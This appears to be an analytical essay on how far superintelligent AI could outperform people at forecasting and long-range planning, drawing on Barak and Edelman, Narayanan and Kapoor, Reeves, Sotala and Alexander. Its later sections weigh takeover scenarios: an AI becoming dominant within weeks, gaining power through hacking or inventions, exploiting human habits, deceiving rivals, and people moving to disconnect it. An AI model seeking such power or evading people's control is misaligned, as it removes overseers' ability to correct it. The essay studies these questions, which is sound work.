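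More importantly, Barak and Edelman argue that a superintelligence would face people who have AI tools of their own. Their example of chess suggests that such help may not last. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a computer could consistently beat computers alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since the much stronger program AlphaZero appeared, and they presume that the human partner would now be superfluous. AI Impacts doubts that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are perfectly predictable.

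The contest between companies would be a direct test, but it would take many companies and many years. Forecasting offers a quicker test. If Barak and Edelman are right, an AI's lead over people should shrink on questions about events several years ahead, but nobody has yet been able to check this. A reader of their essay objected that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that worked, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy could work. That would be a fair objection if they claimed that a large advantage was impossible, but they claim only that it is unlikely.

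### Forecasting as a test case

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if those people worked in teams and had simple software. They reasoned that people are far from the limit in chess but close to it in many other tasks, including geopolitical forecasting, where they attributed most of the remaining error to chance.

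*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, says that events have refuted, or soon will, the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. The forecasting results so far are inconclusive. The best bots tied with Metaculus's professionals in 2026, which could be because both are near a ceiling or because the bots are still improving and will overtake them. A clear and lasting lead over such a team would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction, though they never said how large a lead would be meaningful. The comparison would also have to bar the team from using the same AI, because otherwise they could match it by copying its answers and no result could count against the prediction.

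Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study of football and film markets, expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters over the next couple of years. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he compares most forecasts to predicting next month's weather. He thinks that when two top teams meet, even a superintelligence could do little better than a simple rule that gives the favourite a 60% chance. But he withdraws the claim about superintelligence in a footnote, where he allows that "maybe all bets are off".

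Superforecasters still clearly outperformed other people on political questions 300 days ahead, whereas weather forecasters can do little better than historical averages a month ahead. The comparison with next month's weather is therefore too pessimistic for politics. Markets' forecasting errors were 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. Reeves's view would be wrong if AI achieved a much larger reduction on questions as varied as those people care about.

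Reeves rejects the dependence claim. He expects AI to become "wildly superhuman at most things", but not at forecasting. He says that inferring AI will be harmless because it forecasts poorly is like inferring it from AI's failure to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He is right that many kinds of power need little foresight. A program that looks for flaws in software can test each one immediately, and a chemist can test a new compound without knowing who will win the next election. Barak and Edelman also expect AI to surpass people at hacking and some scientific work.

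Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits on AI's power for a different reason. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a law that requires a human signature would restrict a perfect forecaster as much as a poor one. Whether such limits hold depends on how well people enforce them, which is a separate question from how far ahead anyone can predict.

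### Large gains within the limits

Sotala agrees that no system could plan for every possibility, but he denies that people are anywhere near the limit on prediction. The width of the birth canal and the energy neurons use have restricted the size of human brains, and it would be a coincidence if prediction also stopped improving at that size.

Sotala also describes how a machine might do better. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people can handle only about three causes and six changes of state when they imagine how a situation will develop. In one of Klein's examples, a professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. He was roughly right, while less expert people used two of these factors and relied mostly on their political views. The professor expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because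 he thought the government would close more unproductive factories. He could add the government's caution to his next model. Sotala thinks an AI could correct its model in the same way, and could also handle far more causes and investigate several at once.

Sotala argues that considering even a few more causes would help a great deal, since superforecasters saw much further ahead than other people but spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, too little time to consider vastly more factors. But Satopää and colleagues traced the superforecasters' advantage more to lower noise than to better information, which suggests that their success is better evidence that consistency helps than that larger mental models do. A model with thousands of causes would also need enough past cases to estimate their effects, and the Fragile Families teams did not have enough.

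Sotala's comparison of professions is more convincing. He cites research in which weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters developed real expertise, while intelligence analysts, parole officers and stockbrokers mostly did not. The first group gets quick, clear feedback on similar tasks. An AI could practise on old records, but it would still have to wait ten years to find out whether a ten-year forecast was right.

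A subject can nevertheless become more predictable as knowledge improves. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, so Sotala warns against treating today's failures as permanent. He also notes that the consequences of an unforeseeable shock may be predictable once it has happened. Few people expected the attacks of 11 September 2001, but afterwards a good forecaster could estimate how likely the United States was to threaten the Taliban with military action.

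Sotala concludes that an AI might become a dominant power within days or weeks, but his evidence for this is weak. He found no proof that it would take longer, which leaves the possibility open but does not make it likely. He also did not consider how other AI systems might detect and resist such an attempt.

### Plans that need little foresight

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and the planner has a 90% chance of predicting each one correctly. If every prediction must be right and errors are independent, the plan works only 12% of the time. A planner with a 99% chance at each step succeeds 82% of the time. But the weaker planner can do equally well if she notices each failure and has a second method that also works 90% of the time, because both methods will fail at only 1% of steps.

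The main reply to the sceptics' case against long plans is that a capable agent would avoid plans that depend on unpredictable events, and would respond to other surprises as they happened. Chaos alone cannot rule out long plans, since people have reached the Moon in the same chaotic world, with small course corrections on the way.

Barak and Edelman use similar arithmetic to argue that long plans are hard to learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from rewards. If a reward comes only at the end and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, the program completes a 100-step plan about once in 38,000 attempts. When they wrote in 2022, the method had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to train language models to write code, and trainers can reward intermediate steps. The arithmetic shows why learning from a final reward alone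 takes so many attempts, but it doesn't limit the plans a trained system could carry out.

The horizon law also shows how much foresight an agent with quick reactions needs. Suppose a company wants to keep its market share within 5 percentage points of a target. Its managers can measure the share to within 0.1 points, and any error they leave alone doubles every week. The error reaches 5 points after

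log₂(5/0.1) = 5.6 weeks

If the managers review their plans every month and can fully correct any problems they find, they never need to predict more than a month ahead. If they review every quarter, they need to predict 13 weeks ahead, which would require measurements more than a hundred times as precise. An agent that reacts sooner can therefore keep control with worse forecasts.

Steering also has limits. The agent has to keep correcting the system, because errors start to grow again as soon as it stops. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but that lasting control would require new adjustments every day. Corrections can also take a lot of force, as they did in Hübler and Pines's model, and some mistakes, such as starting a war, can't be corrected. Other agents also steer the system. For example, a central bank that sees inflation leaving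 its target will respond, even if it doesn't know who or what caused the change.

### A small edge, many times over

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) predicts that superintelligent machines will forecast only slightly better than people, then explains why a slight advantage could still matter. In its main experiment, the chess program Stockfish chose moves in 100 half-finished games after examining different numbers of positions. Beyond about half a million positions, doubling the number changed its choice only about 5% of the time. Yet the paper states that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60% to 70% of games.

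It gives no calculation for that figure, but a simpler case shows how an advantage accumulates. Suppose two rivals face a series of equally important decisions, and one of them wins a point on each. The more capable rival has a 52% chance of winning each point. The table shows the chance that this rival is ahead at the end. In the last column, the results of any two decisions have a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because many of the decisions depend on the same view about how long a war will last.

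| Decisions | Chance of being ahead, if independent | Chance of being ahead, if slightly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 11 | 55% | 55% |
| 101 | 66% | 61% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 65% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% | 65% |

If the decisions are independent, a tiny edge makes victory almost certain after enough of them. But if they are even slightly correlated, the chance of winning never rises above about 66%, because one mistake shared across decisions can outweigh thousands of small advantages. A government may make a dozen major decisions in a war, which is too few for an edge of this size to matter much.

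Her winnings grow faster if she can reinvest them, as traders on prediction markets can. If she stakes 4% of her money on each bet at even odds, she will typically double it after about 870 bets, as long as her bets don't move the price.

The simplest way for rivals to cancel her edge is to become as capable as she is, which returns her chance on each decision to 50%, even if both sides now decide better than before. They can also learn from her. If they halve her edge after every 100 independent decisions, her expected lead never exceeds 8 points, while luck typically shifts the score by 32 points over 1,000 decisions. Her chance of being ahead peaks at about 66% and then falls to 60% by the 1,000th decision. Rivals can also stop playing if the game is voluntary, as betting is.

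### Alexander's estimates of the ceiling

Writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Scott Alexander gave about 70% odds that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He uses a scale on which random guessing scores −20, the average person about 0, the best AI forecasters 30, professionals 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. To guess the limit of forecasting skill, he asks how high AI would score if its lead over people matched one of three earlier advances.

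Alexander's most cautious analogy is with the small gain that prediction markets made over simple models in Reeves's study, and it gives a maximum score of 56. Another is with Samotsvety, a team of forecasters whose published record suggests a score of about 50, which is 15 points above other professionals. A further 15 points would give 65. His boldest analogy is with chess, where computers can now give the best human players a handicap of 2.4 pawns. He rounds this up to three, which he equates to three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Three times the gap between Samotsvety and the other professionals then gives a score of around 85.

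He translates these scores into a question on which the market says 50% and the event does happen. On average, the three hypothetical AIs would have said 54%, 56% or 62%. These numbers look smaller than they are, because the average includes cases where a good forecaster moved the wrong way. If the AI is well calibrated and its forecasts have a variance of v around 50%, its average forecast for the events that happen is

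0.5 + 2v

and its expected Brier score is 0.25 − v. The last two columns of the table follow from this.

| Analogy | Maximum score | Average forecast for events that happen | Typical forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets and simple models | 56 | 54% | 36% or 64% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety and other professionals | 65 | 56% | 33% or 67% | 0.22 |
| Computers and people at chess | 85 | 62% | 25% or 75% | 0.19 |

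Even on the most cautious estimate, the AI would typically disagree with the market by 14 percentage points on these questions. A trader who could buy contracts for 50 cents when they were worth 64 would quickly make large profits, at least until other traders had similar forecasts.

Alexander admits that he guessed some of the scores, used AI for some of the arithmetic and took Samotsvety's figure from a page that is partly an advertisement. A reviewer thought Samotsvety would score nearer 40 in messier conditions. Changing only that score would lower the second estimate from 65 to 45 and the chess estimate to between 50 and 55.

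Another problem with the scale is that a perfect forecaster would score 100 and assign 100% to every event that happens, but Alexander's AI, with a score of 85, assigns only 62%. Either the last 15 points contain most of the possible improvement, or the translation is wrong. The 54% estimate is safer because it can be compared directly with Reeves's study. Reducing errors by 3% to 6% reduces squared errors by 6% to 12%, and the 8% drop in Brier score from 0.25 to 0.23 falls within that range.

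None of the analogies measures a limit. The first two project another advance as large as a past one, but more advances could follow it. The chess analogy measures how far people are from perfect play in a game without chance or hidden information, so it can't show how much of the error in a political forecast is irreducible. Alexander also suggests that someone who fully understood AI and economics could know almost everything relevant to whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. But the answer also depends on laws nobody has proposed yet and on how voters react to them.

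### One superintelligence or many

A single superintelligence among slower people would be best placed to forecast them. People keep many of their habits for years, so it could learn and exploit a pattern before they changed it, as the few players with long memories did in the minority game. It could also run small trials to see how people reacted. Sotala notes that the Go program AlphaGo trained for about a year in total, while its opponent Lee Sedol had been a professional since 1995. Learning that quickly would help most just after conditions changed, when nobody had much experience of the new ones.

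In this case, the forecasting claim is probably true for events that depend on how people usually react and are neither very near nor very distant, but it remains false for events that depend on chance. The planning claim holds for plans that the system can revise, but not for those that need a long chain of exact predictions. Even a lone superintelligence would lack data on how people respond to one, a problem that Trivedi and colleagues raise. For example, people might tolerate its growing influence for years and then suddenly agree to disconnect it.

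If there are many superintelligences of similar ability, each may forecast ordinary people well but will struggle to forecast its rivals. Where their interests conflict, they can choose at random, hide their intentions or keep changing their methods. A plan that depends on deceiving the others for ten years is unlikely to succeed. When they gain from being predictable, they can also sign binding agreements, which make long-term plans easier for all of them. An outsider might benefit from their competition without being clever, because market prices would reflect their forecasts.

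The dependence claim is false whether there is one superintelligence or many. A single superintelligence could gain power through inventions or hacking without predicting society well. Many could do great harm because they predict one another badly. For example, two of them could misread each other's military preparations and start a war that neither wanted.

Between these cases, one developer may lead for a few months before others catch up. The advantage this gives depends on how many decisions the developer's system informs in that time. With the 52% edge from the earlier example, a general who makes one important decision a week for six months has about a 58% chance of coming out ahead, while a trading system that makes a thousand independent bets a day over the same period is almost certain to come out ahead.
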